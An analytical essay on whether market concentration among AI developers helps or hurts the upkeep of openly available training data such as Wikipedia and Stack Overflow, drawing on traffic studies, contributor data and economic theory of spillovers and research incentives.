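# Does concentration among AI developers help or hurt the upkeep of the training-data commons?

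## The training-data commons and what its upkeep requires

The training-data commons is the openly accessible human-made content, both existing and newly published, on which AI developers train their models. It includes encyclopaedia articles, news reports, books, computer code, photographs, forum threads and answers to technical questions. People made most of it for other people, for reasons unrelated to AI. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists, lawyers and the people who run sites that host this content have worried that AI products weaken the reasons for publishing, and so reduce the supply of material for later models. Part of the worry concerns market structure, because a market with one or two AI developers might treat the people who create training data better or worse than a market with many.

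### What the commons contains and how models use it

In *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*, Huang and Siddarth (2023) include both the internet's shared infrastructure, from cables to standards bodies, and the information itself, which is the part relevant here: wikis, archived web pages, freely licensed images and public code, but also discussion sites such as Reddit and newspapers such as *The Guardian*. In *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons*, Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues (2025) include only works in the public domain or under a free and open licence. They also count the volunteers, museums and archives that maintain the collections. Huang and Siddarth's wider definition of the information is more useful for questions about training, because crawlers (programs that collect web pages) take both newspaper articles and Wikipedia pages, regardless of who owns them.

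To train a model, a developer runs enormous quantities of text through it and adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, until it predicts the text well. Much of the web text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that collects web pages into an open archive. Williams (2026) points out in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* that rival companies start from this same base, even while they spend growing sums on data of their own. Readers' judgements also shape the training data. For example, OpenAI used Reddit users' votes to pick the pages for WebText, an early training set for its GPT models.

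The other use is look-up. When someone asks a chatbot about this morning's news or the current version of a software library, the system fetches live pages and writes an answer from them. A developer has already gotten most of the value of a page it has trained on, whereas look-up requires the page to stay online and someone to keep it current.

How much developers need the commons is disputed. Williams cites an estimate by Nikhil Kandpal and Colin Raffel that paying people to write the training text would cost more than everything else in building a major model, and concludes that the text accounts for most of the models' value. The estimate doesn't establish that conclusion, because the cost of producing text can differ from the value it adds to a model. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that developers are becoming less dependent on human text. They write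 that developers advanced the frontier until late 2024 mainly by adding human-produced data, and have since relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. If Goldstein and Salib are right, developers have less to lose from a shrinking commons than they had in 2022, at least where answers are checkable, though look-up still depends on fresh pages.

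### Why copying does not use it up

Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons" is the classic account of how a shared resource can be ruined. Hardin imagined a pasture open to every herder. Each herder who adds an animal gets the whole benefit and bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass, so everyone adds animals until the pasture fails. Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics for this work, replied in 1990 that Hardin had described open access, a resource with no rules. Many real commons have members and rules, and Ostrom documented irrigation systems, fisheries and alpine pastures that communities had kept going for centuries.

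However many developers copy Wikipedia, the text remains intact. The work of maintaining it does run down, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, because curating, documenting and hosting the text and defending its licence all take somebody's time or money. On hosting, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that crawlers accounted for 65% of its most expensive traffic and that the bandwidth it used for multimedia downloads had grown by 50% since January 2024.

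The flow of new content can also shrink while the stock stays intact. An encyclopaedia that nobody edits still exists, but it gradually goes out of date and its errors remain. The main danger to the training-data commons is therefore too little contribution, rather than the overuse Hardin described.

Ostrom's conditions for a lasting commons still apply to training data. They include clear boundaries and rules that tie what members may take to what they contribute. The open web has little of either. A site can list unwanted crawlers in its robots.txt file, but this works only if crawlers identify themselves accurately and comply. Noroozian and colleagues add that blocking is indiscriminate. It also shuts out researchers and web archives, and as free data becomes scarce, the few companies that can afford to buy data gain an advantage.

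### The loop

People publish for advertising income, a wage, a reputation, or the expectation that someone will answer their question next time. Developers train models on copies of this material, and the models then answer questions that people used to take to the original sites. With fewer visits, a news site sells fewer advertisements and subscriptions, and Wikipedia has fewer readers who notice a mistake, fix it and become editors. Some contributors stop publishing, so the next model trains on material that is older, scarcer or increasingly written by other models.

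Huang and Siddarth described this in 2023, months after ChatGPT's release, borrowing the phrase "paradox of reuse" from earlier research on Wikipedia. Each step in the chain is uncertain. The person who asks a chatbot might never have visited the site, and a contributor who writes for pleasure may not care how many people read. But there are signs of withdrawal. For example, activity on the programming site Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable sites in Russia and China.

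The loop depends on an externality, a harm that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. A developer whose chatbot draws readers away from Wikipedia keeps the revenue from those readers, while the damage to Wikipedia falls on its editors and on every developer that trains on it. The developer responsible therefore bears only part of the loss. The size of that part depends on the developer's share of the AI market, so it varies with how concentrated the market is.

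### What upkeep consists of

Upkeep means whatever keeps the flow coming. It takes four main forms, and they reach different people.

Payment, usually for a licence, goes to the copyright owner. A salaried reporter's employer owns the copyright, so the money helps the reporter only if the publisher spends it on reporting. Independent creators, such as bloggers and illustrators, often own their work outright but are too small for a developer to negotiate with individually. Volunteers mostly receive no payment. Wikipedia editors have already released their text under a free licence, and Noroozian and colleagues note that a collaborative commons has no single owner who could receive the money.

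Credit means naming and linking the source. It costs a developer little and suits people who work for standing or for the good of the project. Williams, following the legal scholar Yochai Benkler, describes open-source programmers and academic scientists as people of this kind, whose choice of work depends little on market prices. Credit does not cover a newsroom's expenses, however.

Nearly every source receives readers from search engines or chatbots, so losing this traffic is serious. Publishers and independent creators earn advertising income from visits, and volunteer projects recruit from their readers.

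Direct funding covers grants, server costs and donated engineering. It goes more to the organisations that host content than to the people who write it. It may be the only kind of funding that suits sites that give all their content away.

Some developers would also count releasing models that anyone can use as a form of upkeep. Noroozian and colleagues are unpersuaded, arguing that such models often remain closed to outside scrutiny and give contributors too little recognition. A Stack Overflow contributor may well benefit from using a free model, but that gives them no particular reason to write more answers.

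### Three markets, and how concentrated each is

"Concentration" here can mean that a few firms dominate the sale of AI services, dominate the purchase of content, or control readers' access to content through search.

OpenAI, Google with its Gemini models, and Anthropic with Claude lead the sale of AI services. Their shares vary a great deal depending on what is counted. For consumers, Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) uses estimates of visits to seven chatbot websites from the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb. Graphite's figures, reported in EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026), also include mobile app use. For businesses, Menlo Ventures (2026), an investor in Anthropic, estimates spending on APIs, which let a company's own software call a model, in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*. Kharazian (2026), in *New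 Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, counts how many American customers of the payments company Ramp pay each developer. A business can pay several developers, so Kharazian's figures are not shares of a whole.

| What the figure counts | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to seven chatbot websites, October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | Momentic |
| Web and app sessions on six chatbots, September 2026 | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% | EconoTimes |
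| Business spending on APIs, 2026 | 31% | 9% | 55% | Menlo Ventures |
| US businesses on Ramp that pay the developer, October 2026 | 40.6% | – | 44.8% | Kharazian |

Hale (2026), *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, put ChatGPT's share lower still in June. The leading firms rank differently among consumers and businesses, but few firms have a substantial share of either market. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a common measure of concentration, is the sum of the squared percentage shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. It is about 3,970 for website visits and about 4,070 for API spending, each roughly equivalent to a market of two and a half equal firms. For Graphite's sessions it is more than 6,500. The 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

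The positions within that small group change quickly, though. ChatGPT's share of the website visits fell from 76.5% in February 2025 to 53.7% in May 2026, then recovered somewhat. Korinek and Vipra write in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model when they first wrote about the market in September 2023, and that fourteen months later 16 laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4. They found competition fierce but still expected pressure towards concentration, because training a model costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs little. Goldstein and Salib respond that competitors can cheaply match the best model six months later, so a leader cannot lock them out.

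Open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, are the main evidence for that answer. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best of them have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026, though Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cybersecurity skills at six to seven months. Menlo Ventures attributes 19% of business usage but only 4% of spending to open-weight models, so a unit of use brings in about a sixth as much revenue as it does on a closed model. This helps keep prices down for customers, but open-weight developers train on the same public text and collect very little revenue from which they could pay for the upkeep of the commons.

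The market for buying content is much harder to measure. Developers have signed licences with some publishers and platforms since 2023, but they obtained most training text without buying it, so market shares based on purchases would leave most of it out. The sums are small beside the industry's income. Williams puts the money flowing back to creators in the low billions of dollars, most of it from a single settlement of about $1.5 billion between Anthropic and book authors, while Menlo Ventures puts business spending on deployed AI at $177 billion this year. Concentration among buyers of content need not mirror concentration among sellers of AI, because a developer with few customers may still bid for an archive while one with many decides it can do without.

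Access to readers through search is the most concentrated of the three markets, and the steadiest. Google had 91.05% of search worldwide in October 2026, according to Searchlab's *Search engine market share statistics 2026* (2026), which takes the figure from the web-analytics firm Statcounter. That share alone gives a concentration index of about 8,300. In the United States, Search Engine Journal gives Google 84.13% and Microsoft's Bing 10.52%. Google's yearly average worldwide has stayed between 89.81% and 92.63% since 2010, according to MPG ONE's *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* (2026). These figures leave out questions that people now ask chatbots, so they overstate Google's share of all searches for information, but they are still a fair guide to who controls the readers a publisher gets from search.

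Those readers are getting scarcer. Searchlab cites an estimate that 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click on any result. Google also places AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, above its results, and it is the only company with a large position in both AI services and search. A site that relies on Google for readers has little power to bargain over how Google's models use the site's pages, however many AI developers there are.

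### Two rival hypotheses

One hypothesis is that concentration helps. Suppose that spending a million dollars on a volunteer-run site would raise AI developers' combined revenue by three million, divided in proportion to their market shares. A monopolist would collect all three million and would gladly pay. A firm with ChatGPT's 56.6% of visits would collect about $1.7 million and would still pay. One with Gemini's 24.7% would collect about $740,000 and would prefer that someone else pay, as would each firm in a market of twenty small developers. Economists call the share of the benefit that the investor keeps appropriability and the rest a spillover. Goldstein and Salib defend some market power on related grounds, arguing that the prospect of profit funds innovation, though they have investment in models in mind.

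The other hypothesis is that competition helps. A newspaper that five developers want can use their competing offers to get a better price. If only one developer is left, it can make a low offer and wait, since the newspaper has nowhere else to sell. Economists call this monopsony, or buyer power. On this view, the monopolist of the first hypothesis may well gain from a healthy commons and still pay contributors as little as it can.

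The two hypotheses fit different contributors. Bidding can raise the price only of something its owner can withhold, such as a newspaper's archive behind a paywall. Nobody can withhold Wikipedia, so developers don't need to outbid each other for it. A developer that pays for Wikipedia's upkeep does so because it expects to gain enough from a better Wikipedia to cover the cost, even if its rivals also benefit without paying.

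## How contributors respond when AI systems use their work

Market structure can affect the training-data commons only if contributors react to what AI developers do. If contributors published just as much whether or not they lost readers or income or had consented to the use of their work, the number of developers would affect who gets paid but not the supply of content. Research since 2022 shows that many contributors do react, in some places by cutting their output by a third or more. They have several reasons, and money or recognition can address only some of them.

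One reason contributions may fall is the "paradox of reuse", which Dario Taraborelli described in 2015. As outside systems use more of a site's content, the site loses visitors and therefore future contributors. Google's information boxes, which show facts from Wikipedia beside the search results, were an earlier example. With AI products, people with routine questions may also no longer need public answers, because a chatbot can answer them privately. Creators may also object to AI training on their work without permission, even if they have lost no readers.

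### Readers who stay on the results page

The strongest evidence on diverted readers comes from a randomised experiment with Google's AI Overviews. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 Americans, who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension removed every overview and moved the ordinary results up. Another 396 saw Google's page as usual. The rest used Google's conversational AI Mode, but so many of them dropped out or evaded it that their results are not very informative. When Google produced an overview, people who saw it clicked through to outside sites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people whose extension hid it, a 38% reduction. The two groups clicked about equally often on searches without an overview, so other explanations for the gap are unlikely. In July, Agarwal (2026) presented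 a slightly higher revised estimate of 39.8%.

Google produced overviews for 42% of the searches, so the loss across all searches is about 16% of clicks, and it will grow if overviews become more common. People who saw overviews did not search more often or report a better experience, and they clicked on advertisements about as often as the others. Nearly all the loss came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. Overviews further down made no measurable difference, though Google does not choose their position at random. All participants used Chrome on desktop computers, and the experiment measured clicks but not how publishers responded to having fewer readers.

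*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview* (2026), an observational study, also reports that members of an online panel clicked on search results less often when the page had an overview (8% of visits) than when it did not (15%). Some of that gap may exist because Google shows overviews for searches that would have led to fewer clicks anyway. Panel members clicked on a source cited in the overview in only 1% of visits to pages that had one.

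Wikipedia publishes daily view counts for every article, so its traffic losses are easier to study. Google began showing AI overviews to some American users in March 2024 and did not extend them to India, Japan, Brazil or Indonesia until August. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses the delay to compare 52,262 English articles with the same articles in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. It estimates that overviews cut views of the English articles by about 15%. The estimated loss was largest for articles on culture, about 20%, and smallest for articles on science and technology, about 7%.

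The 15% estimate depends heavily on the method. English articles fell 16.6%, from an average of 1,458 views a day to 1,216, and the other four editions fell 13.5%, from about 153 views to about 133. The main model subtracts that drop of 20 views from the English drop of 242 and attributes the remaining 220 or so to overviews. The subtraction assumes that a seasonal dip takes the same number of readers from a large edition as from a small one. An equal percentage dip seems more plausible, and when Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan model proportional changes, their estimate falls to 3.5%. Another specification gives 8.1%. They prefer absolute numbers because advertising income depends on them. They also note that many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the United States and had not yet seen overviews, which lowers all of these estimates. A loss looks likely, but it could be anything from a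 few per cent to somewhat more than 15%.

Much less is known about Wikipedia's editors. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, cite a study in which both views and edits fell more on articles that closely matched ChatGPT's answers. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite older research showing that the size of Wikipedia's audience affects how much its contributors write. If so, fewer readers should eventually mean fewer edits, but nobody has traced the whole path from AI Overviews to out-of-date articles. In 2013, Aaron Halfaker and colleagues had already reported a decline in participation on Wikipedia, so a falling number of editors is by itself weak evidence that AI is the cause.

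### Questions that people stop asking in public

Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, was shrinking before ChatGPT, but the decline then sped up. Weekly posts fell from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, and then to 40,000 within six months of ChatGPT's release. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) separates the new decline from the old one by comparing the site with four others where ChatGPT was harder to reach or less useful (the Russian version of Stack Overflow, the Chinese site Segmentfault and two mathematics forums). Relative to these sites, Stack Overflow lost 15% of its posts on average over the six months, and 25% by the end of April 2023.

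The comparison sites are all far smaller than Stack Overflow. ChatGPT affected them too, because some Russian and Chinese programmers got around the restrictions, so del Rio-Chanona and colleagues treat 25% as a lower bound. The result holds when they drop the Russian and Chinese sites. They did not extend the analysis past mid-2023 because by then models had become good at mathematics and available in Russia and China, leaving no unaffected site for comparison.

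The number of questions fell by only about 10%, an estimate barely distinguishable from chance, so answers must have fallen more. Experienced users especially cut back on answering. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that people get less recognition for their answers when fewer programmers are there to see them. If so, the loss of routine questions would also lead people who never wanted a chatbot's help to stop writing, because their audience has shrunk.

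ChatGPT seems to have reduced activity on Stack Overflow but not, at least at first, on Reddit. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, estimated that it reduced Stack Overflow's traffic by about a million visitors a day, or 12%, compared with a weighted mix of other large websites whose traffic had previously tracked Stack Overflow's. Questions on the site's 50 most popular topics also fell relative to the same months a year earlier. The same comparison for Reddit communities about the same technologies showed no detectable decline. They attribute the difference to Reddit's stronger social ties, since people go there for company as well as for answers.

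Kim and colleagues' data end in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release, so they would not show a slower decline on Reddit. The researchers also cite later research in which expert users posted less in some Reddit communities with many loyal members, which fits poorly with the idea that social ties protect a community. In the same research, newcomers posted more in communities devoted to factual topics, possibly with a chatbot's help.

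By late 2025 the decline on Stack Overflow was much larger. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, examined more than two million questions about 30 programming languages and found that, three years after ChatGPT's release, new questions were about 80% below their earlier trend. They had no comparison site and projected two years of data three years ahead, so the 80% also includes the effects of any other changes in programmers' habits since 2022.

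Han and colleagues also used a language model, checked against human ratings, to grade 54,600 Python questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from 33% to 7% of the total, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The easy questions disappeared mainly from subjects that Stack Overflow already covered extensively, where a model trained on it would do best. We would expect this pattern if people stopped posting because a chatbot could already help them.

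### Photographers whose pictures entered a training set

In the summer of 2020 the stock-photo site Unsplash released 25,000 of its users' pictures as a dataset for training AI. Photographers could not opt out and received no payment. In *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (2024), Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues compared 8,298 photographers in the dataset with 3,754 who had qualified but were left out. After the release, uploads by photographers in the dataset fell by about 38% relative to the others. Professionals cut back more than amateurs, and photographers in the dataset were slightly more likely to leave the site than those left out.

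This decline began in 2020, before any AI product competed with Unsplash, so it cannot have started because AI products drew readers away. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion became widely available in August 2022, and Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, an account of the study from a co-author's business school, notes that the drop deepened from then on. Both groups of photographers faced the new competition, so the wider gap between them probably reflects a growing awareness of what the dataset was for. The photographers' activity on Instagram did not change, which suggests that they had not given up photography or moved their pictures there.

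The main weakness is that photographers in the dataset had been uploading about three times as many pictures as the others. Uploads in both groups had followed similar trends before the release, but prolific photographers have more room to cut back, and a burst of activity that got someone into the dataset might have faded anyway. The researchers also did not ask the photographers for their reasons. Affected photographers were three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service whose terms bar AI training, but this could equally reflect an objection to the use of their work without consent or a wish to earn money from pictures that had turned out to be valuable.

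### Whether only redundant content disappears

Some of the lost content may be worth very little. A beginner's question that Stack Overflow has answered fifty times adds almost nothing to a training set, and if a chatbot handles it, the people who used to answer have more time for new problems. *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* (Gans, 2024) formalizes this view. In its model, people contribute to a public good, but each is tempted to leave the work to others. An AI system trained on their contributions can produce similar ones, which gives people more reason to make contributions that are harder to supply. The combined quality of human and AI contributions therefore rises.

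Gans's model would predict the shift towards harder questions on Stack Overflow. But the share of hard questions can grow while their number falls. Suppose the earlier trend would have produced 100 questions, 15 of them advanced. If only 20 appeared and 54% of those were advanced, there would be about 11 advanced questions, roughly a quarter fewer. This calculation is rough because it applies the mix of Python questions to the total for 30 languages and assumes that the mix would otherwise have stayed the same. Still, it makes it unlikely that programmers are posting more hard questions than before.

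The evidence from the first six months also casts doubt on the view that only poor material vanished. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no change in the votes posts received, but the average score should have risen if ChatGPT had mainly removed bad posts. Votes are an imprecise measure, since a site with fewer visitors also has fewer voters and an improvement could go unnoticed. Duplicate questions, however, make up only about 3% of posts, far too few to account for the decline.

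Studies disagree about which users cut back most. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that people with 11 to 100 earlier posts reduced their posting by about 22%, as much as people with one to ten, while first-time posters reduced theirs by 8%. Burtch and colleagues found that newer users were the most likely to leave. The difference may arise partly because Burtch and colleagues looked at the age of accounts that asked questions, while del Rio-Chanona and colleagues counted the earlier posts of everyone who asked or answered. Kim and colleagues, who followed users for a year after ChatGPT's release, found that habitual answerers each wrote about 0.2 fewer answers per week, down from a starting level of about 3.8. Askers accepted a larger share of the remaining answers, which suggests that the most useful answerers kept writing, but less often.

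Kim and colleagues also report that habitual askers began to write more answers on average, though the number who answered any questions fell from 7,308 before ChatGPT's release to 3,413 afterwards. Their answers became more similar to those OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model wrote for the same questions, and askers accepted fewer of them. The study had no comparison group, and some of these people would have stopped answering anyway. Still, some of the new answers may be chatbot text posted under a human name.

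The loss on Unsplash clearly went beyond duplicates. According to Esade, the researchers estimate that the dataset's release reduced the variety of new images by about 4% and increased repetition by 2.5% over three years. These effects are much smaller than the fall in uploads, so a good part of what disappeared was replaceable.

Gans's optimistic result also requires the AI system's contributions to join the public good. ChatGPT's answers mostly stay in private conversations, where other programmers cannot find, correct or reuse them. Those conversations give OpenAI data to learn from that its competitors lack, an advantage that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues expect to grow as open data becomes scarcer. This complicates the argument that a dominant developer will maintain the commons because it collects most of the benefit. Such a developer also has the largest private substitute for a site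 like Stack Overflow, and may have little objection if the site's decline leaves rivals short of data.

### What payment and credit could repair

Payment can make up for diverted readers if those readers brought in income. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan calculate that a site that sold advertising and lost as many views as they estimate Wikipedia did would lose between $36 million and $102 million a year. Under their 3.5% estimate, the loss would be about a quarter of that. Either sum is small compared with what businesses spend on AI, so the question is whether any developer has a reason to pay. Wikipedia carries no advertising, and money can pay for its servers and staff but can't replace the editors it recruits from its readers.

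Crediting sources is a weak remedy for lost readers. AI overviews already cite their sources, but people almost never click the links, and a link can support a publisher or recruit a volunteer only if readers follow it.

A licence could give photographers like those on Unsplash both payment and consent, but its effect would depend on which of the two they had missed. If they mainly wanted a share of the commercial value, even an automatic fee might bring some of them back. If they resented having no say, they would need a real option to refuse. Credit seems unlikely to help much, because image generators don't normally trace a picture back to particular photographers.

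Neither remedy brings back the questions that programmers no longer need to ask. Those programmers have no grievance to address, and paying people to post questions they can already answer privately would produce clutter. Recognition might, however, keep the people who answer. In *Good Question!* (2026), Wachs, Röseler and colleagues gave anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen new questions on Stack Overflow between June and October 2022 and followed 22,856 people who had asked one. Over the next four weeks, an upvote raised the chance that its recipient asked another question by 6.3%, and the chance that they answered someone else's by 12.9%. A second upvote had no additional effect, and the effect on answering lasted at least twelve weeks.

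Much of that effect on answering came from visibility. An upvoted question ranks higher, so it is more likely to attract an answer, and people who have received help are more willing to help others. This kind of credit needs an audience, which AI products take away. The experiment also ended shortly before ChatGPT's release, and being named as a source by an AI developer is quite different from being upvoted by a fellow programmer. Even if the effect carried over in full, a gain of 6% or 13% would offset little of an 80% shortfall. Public awards do better. Wachs and colleagues cite experiments in which symbolic awards raised the retention of Wikipedia editors by about 20%.

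Money can harm volunteer sites. Wachs and colleagues cite earlier studies in which payment displaced contributors' own motives. In *From Competition to Collaboration*, Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026) argue that users who see a forum earning money from their unpaid answers may lose trust in it and leave, and that the forum may come to serve its sponsor. They propose an exchange without money, in which an AI developer sends a forum the questions its model cannot resolve and the forum decides which to publish. The developer gets expert answers to train on, and the forum gets new questions to replace some of those it has lost.

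In simulations with real questions from the Stack Exchange forums, the developer obtained 51% to 63% of the learning value it would have had if both sides had shared all their information, and the forum achieved 58% to 70% of the possible engagement. Nobody has tried the scheme on a live forum, where volunteers might not want to spend time correcting a company's model. The simulations also include only one AI developer. On a public forum, every rival could read and train on the answers, so a developer with many competitors would have a reason to let them ask the questions.

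## Theory of who captures the return on paying for upkeep

A developer that pays to keep a public forum or encyclopaedia going improves its rivals' models along with its own. The same problem arises in industrial research, where one firm's discoveries often help its competitors, and economists have argued since the 1940s about whether large firms or competing firms do more research. Their arguments also apply to upkeep, except that a firm can usually keep part of its research to itself for a while, whereas no developer can stop another from training on Wikipedia.

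### How a firm's share limits what it pays

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that spending X million dollars on the upkeep of open sites is worth 20√X million dollars to AI developers as a group, and that each developer receives a part of this value equal to its market share. Each additional million spent then adds less value than the one before. Spending 25 million dollars produces 100 million in value, while spending 100 million produces only 200 million.

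A developer with market share s (0.5 for half the market) gains 20s√X when total upkeep spending is X, with both amounts in millions of dollars. It keeps paying until another dollar of upkeep returns only a dollar to it, which happens when 10s/√X = 1, or X = 100s². A monopolist therefore spends $100 million. Two equal firms spend $25 million between them, however they split it, because neither would profit from raising the total further. Four equal firms spend $6.25 million in total.

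| Market shares | Spending on upkeep ($ million) | Value to all developers ($ million) | Value minus spending ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 36 | 120 | 84 |
| Two equal firms | 25 | 100 | 75 |
| Four equal firms | 6.25 | 50 | 43.75 |

With shares of 60, 20 and 20 percent, the largest firm pays the whole 36 million. Each small firm would pay only until total spending reached 4 million, so once the large firm has paid, the small ones have no reason to add more. They receive 24 million each without paying, while the large firm keeps 36 million after paying, only 50 percent more than a firm a third of its size.

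The economist Mancur Olson argues in *collective action* (2008) that groups often fail to act on interests all their members share. Members benefit whether or not they contribute, so those with little at stake leave the cost to the one with the most. Olson calls this the "exploitation of the great by the small". He adds that small groups can sometimes overcome it with selective incentives, which are rewards that only contributors receive. For example, a site could offer a faster and cleaner data feed to developers that pay.

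In this example, the size of the largest firm matters more than overall concentration. A market with two equal firms scores 5,000 on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and the 60-20-20 market scores 4,400, yet spending is higher in the second market. The market in chatbot websites is about as concentrated as one with two and a half equal firms, which would spend 16 million, but ChatGPT's actual share of visits would justify spending about 32 million.

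The share of money matters here, though, and visits are only a rough guide to it. Open-weight developers account for 4% of business spending, so they would pay about $160,000 even if they were a single firm.

The example also assumes that developers keep all the value of better data. If better text improves every model equally and the developers then compete on price, much of the gain goes to their customers, and the developers have even less reason to pay for upkeep. Customers benefit from this until the text stops improving.

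### Why a market leader might pay more, or less

Joseph Schumpeter made the classic case for large firms in 1942. According to Shapiro's *Competition and Innovation* (2012), Schumpeter thought that firms invest in something new because they hope for a period of market power afterwards, and that large firms can spread the cost over more sales and are better able to finance research. Shapiro finds the financing argument weaker now that small firms can raise money from investors. The point about sales applies directly to upkeep, since a developer with a hundred million users gains more from a slightly better encyclopaedia than one with a million.

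Kenneth Arrow argued the opposite twenty years later. His *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) compares what an invention is worth to a monopolist with what it is worth to an inventor who sells it to a competitive industry. Suppose customers buy 100 − p units at a price of p dollars, and the invention cuts the cost of a unit from $60 to $50. Before the invention, the monopolist sells 20 units at $80 and earns $400. Afterward it sells 25 at $75 and earns $625, so the invention is worth $225 to it. In the competitive industry, the price before the invention is $60 and customers buy 40 units. The inventor can charge producers $10 a unit to use it, and earns $400.

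The monopolist gains less than the inventor because part of its new profit replaces profit it already had, whereas the inventor had no earlier profit. Economists call this the replacement effect. For a radical invention, the gap between the two incentives is exactly the monopolist's old profit.

The replacement effect would apply to a developer deciding whether to pay doctors for medical answers that only it may use. A developer that already serves most hospitals would count only the extra profit from better answers, while one with no hospital customers would count all the profit it made from hospitals. However, Arrow's comparison assumes that the inventor can charge everyone who uses the invention, and a newcomer that funded Wikipedia could charge nobody. Arrow concedes that monopoly could still provide the stronger incentive if "appropriability may be greater under monopoly than under competition",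 and this exception fits the upkeep of open data well.

Arrow's monopolist also faces no potential challengers. Arrow considers a temporary monopoly, which newcomers can break into with their own innovations, closer to competition. The AI market looks more like a temporary monopoly because its leaders have changed places so quickly.

In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery analyzed a monopolist that could lose its position to a new entrant. Suppose the monopolist earns 400, but would earn only 150 if a rival obtained a valuable resource and entered the market, where the rival would also earn 150. The monopolist would pay up to 250 to get the resource first, while the rival would pay at most 150. The monopolist can outbid the rival because two competing firms together earn less than a monopolist alone. By the same reasoning, a leading AI developer with profits to protect may well outbid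 everyone for a newspaper's archive.

Pre-emption of this kind rewards only contributors who can exclude others. It also gives the leader a reason to buy an archive that it will hardly use. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objects that the result holds only if the winner of a patent cannot resell it. If the winner can resell, a more efficient entrant always wins the race. Similarly, a small developer that could resell its licence might outbid the leader, knowing that the leader would later buy it. A licence that forbids resale would preserve the leader's advantage.

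Shapiro argues that Schumpeter and Arrow are compatible, because an investment pays when two conditions hold. The firm must be able to win or protect profitable sales by offering customers something better (contestability), and it must keep enough of the resulting benefit (appropriability). A third principle, synergy, concerns ability more than incentive. The idea is that firms innovate better when they combine complementary assets.

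Shapiro's formula divides a firm's gain from an improvement into three parts: its existing sales times the increase in profit per sale, the old profit per sale times the number of new sales, and the product of the two increases. Upkeep of an open site improves every developer's model, so no customer has a reason to switch and the second and third parts are close to zero. The first part is proportional to existing sales, as in the upkeep example. Exclusive data can also bring in new customers, so small developers have a reason to want it too.

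Shapiro also warns against confusing competition with imitation. Several well-known models that seem to show competition discouraging research actually show that rapid copying does. He cites Chang-Yang Lee's study of Korean manufacturing, which supports the prediction that research rises with concentration in industries where firms keep little of the benefit, but not in industries where they keep more. Firms that pay for the upkeep of open sites clearly keep little of the benefit. But if free access causes the underfunding, a merger of AI developers is a roundabout remedy, and an agreement to share the cost might work better.

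### Research that benefits rivals, and joint funding

Michael Spence showed in 1984 that spillovers tend to weaken a firm's incentive to invest in research. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin asked in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988) whether cooperation could fix this. In their model, two firms first choose how much research to do and then how much to sell. Each unit of research cuts a firm's own production cost by one unit and its rival's by β, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the spillover. Each additional unit of research costs a firm more than the last.

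D'Aspremont and Jacquemin solve the model for firms that compete throughout (rivalry), agree on research but compete over customers, or cooperate on everything and so act as a monopoly. They compare each case with what would be best for firms and customers together. The table gives results from their formulas for one choice of costs and demand (b = 1, γ = 4 and a − A = 100 in their notation), with rivalry set to 100 in each column. Complete spillover (β = 1) resembles an open site, and no spillover (β = 0) resembles exclusive data.

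| Arrangement | Research, complete spillover | Sales, complete spillover | Benefit to firms and customers, complete spillover | Research, no spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Joint research, rival sales | 229 | 114 | 119 | 47 |
| Monopoly | 267 | 89 | 102 | 53 |
| Best for society | 800 | 267 | 183 | 114 |

When spillovers are complete, the monopoly does the most research of the three because it keeps more of the gain, but it sells the least because it faces no competitor on price. Firms that share only the research do almost as much of it and still compete for customers, so joint research gives the highest overall benefit. That benefit is still far below the best possible, because even cooperating firms ignore their customers' share of the gain.

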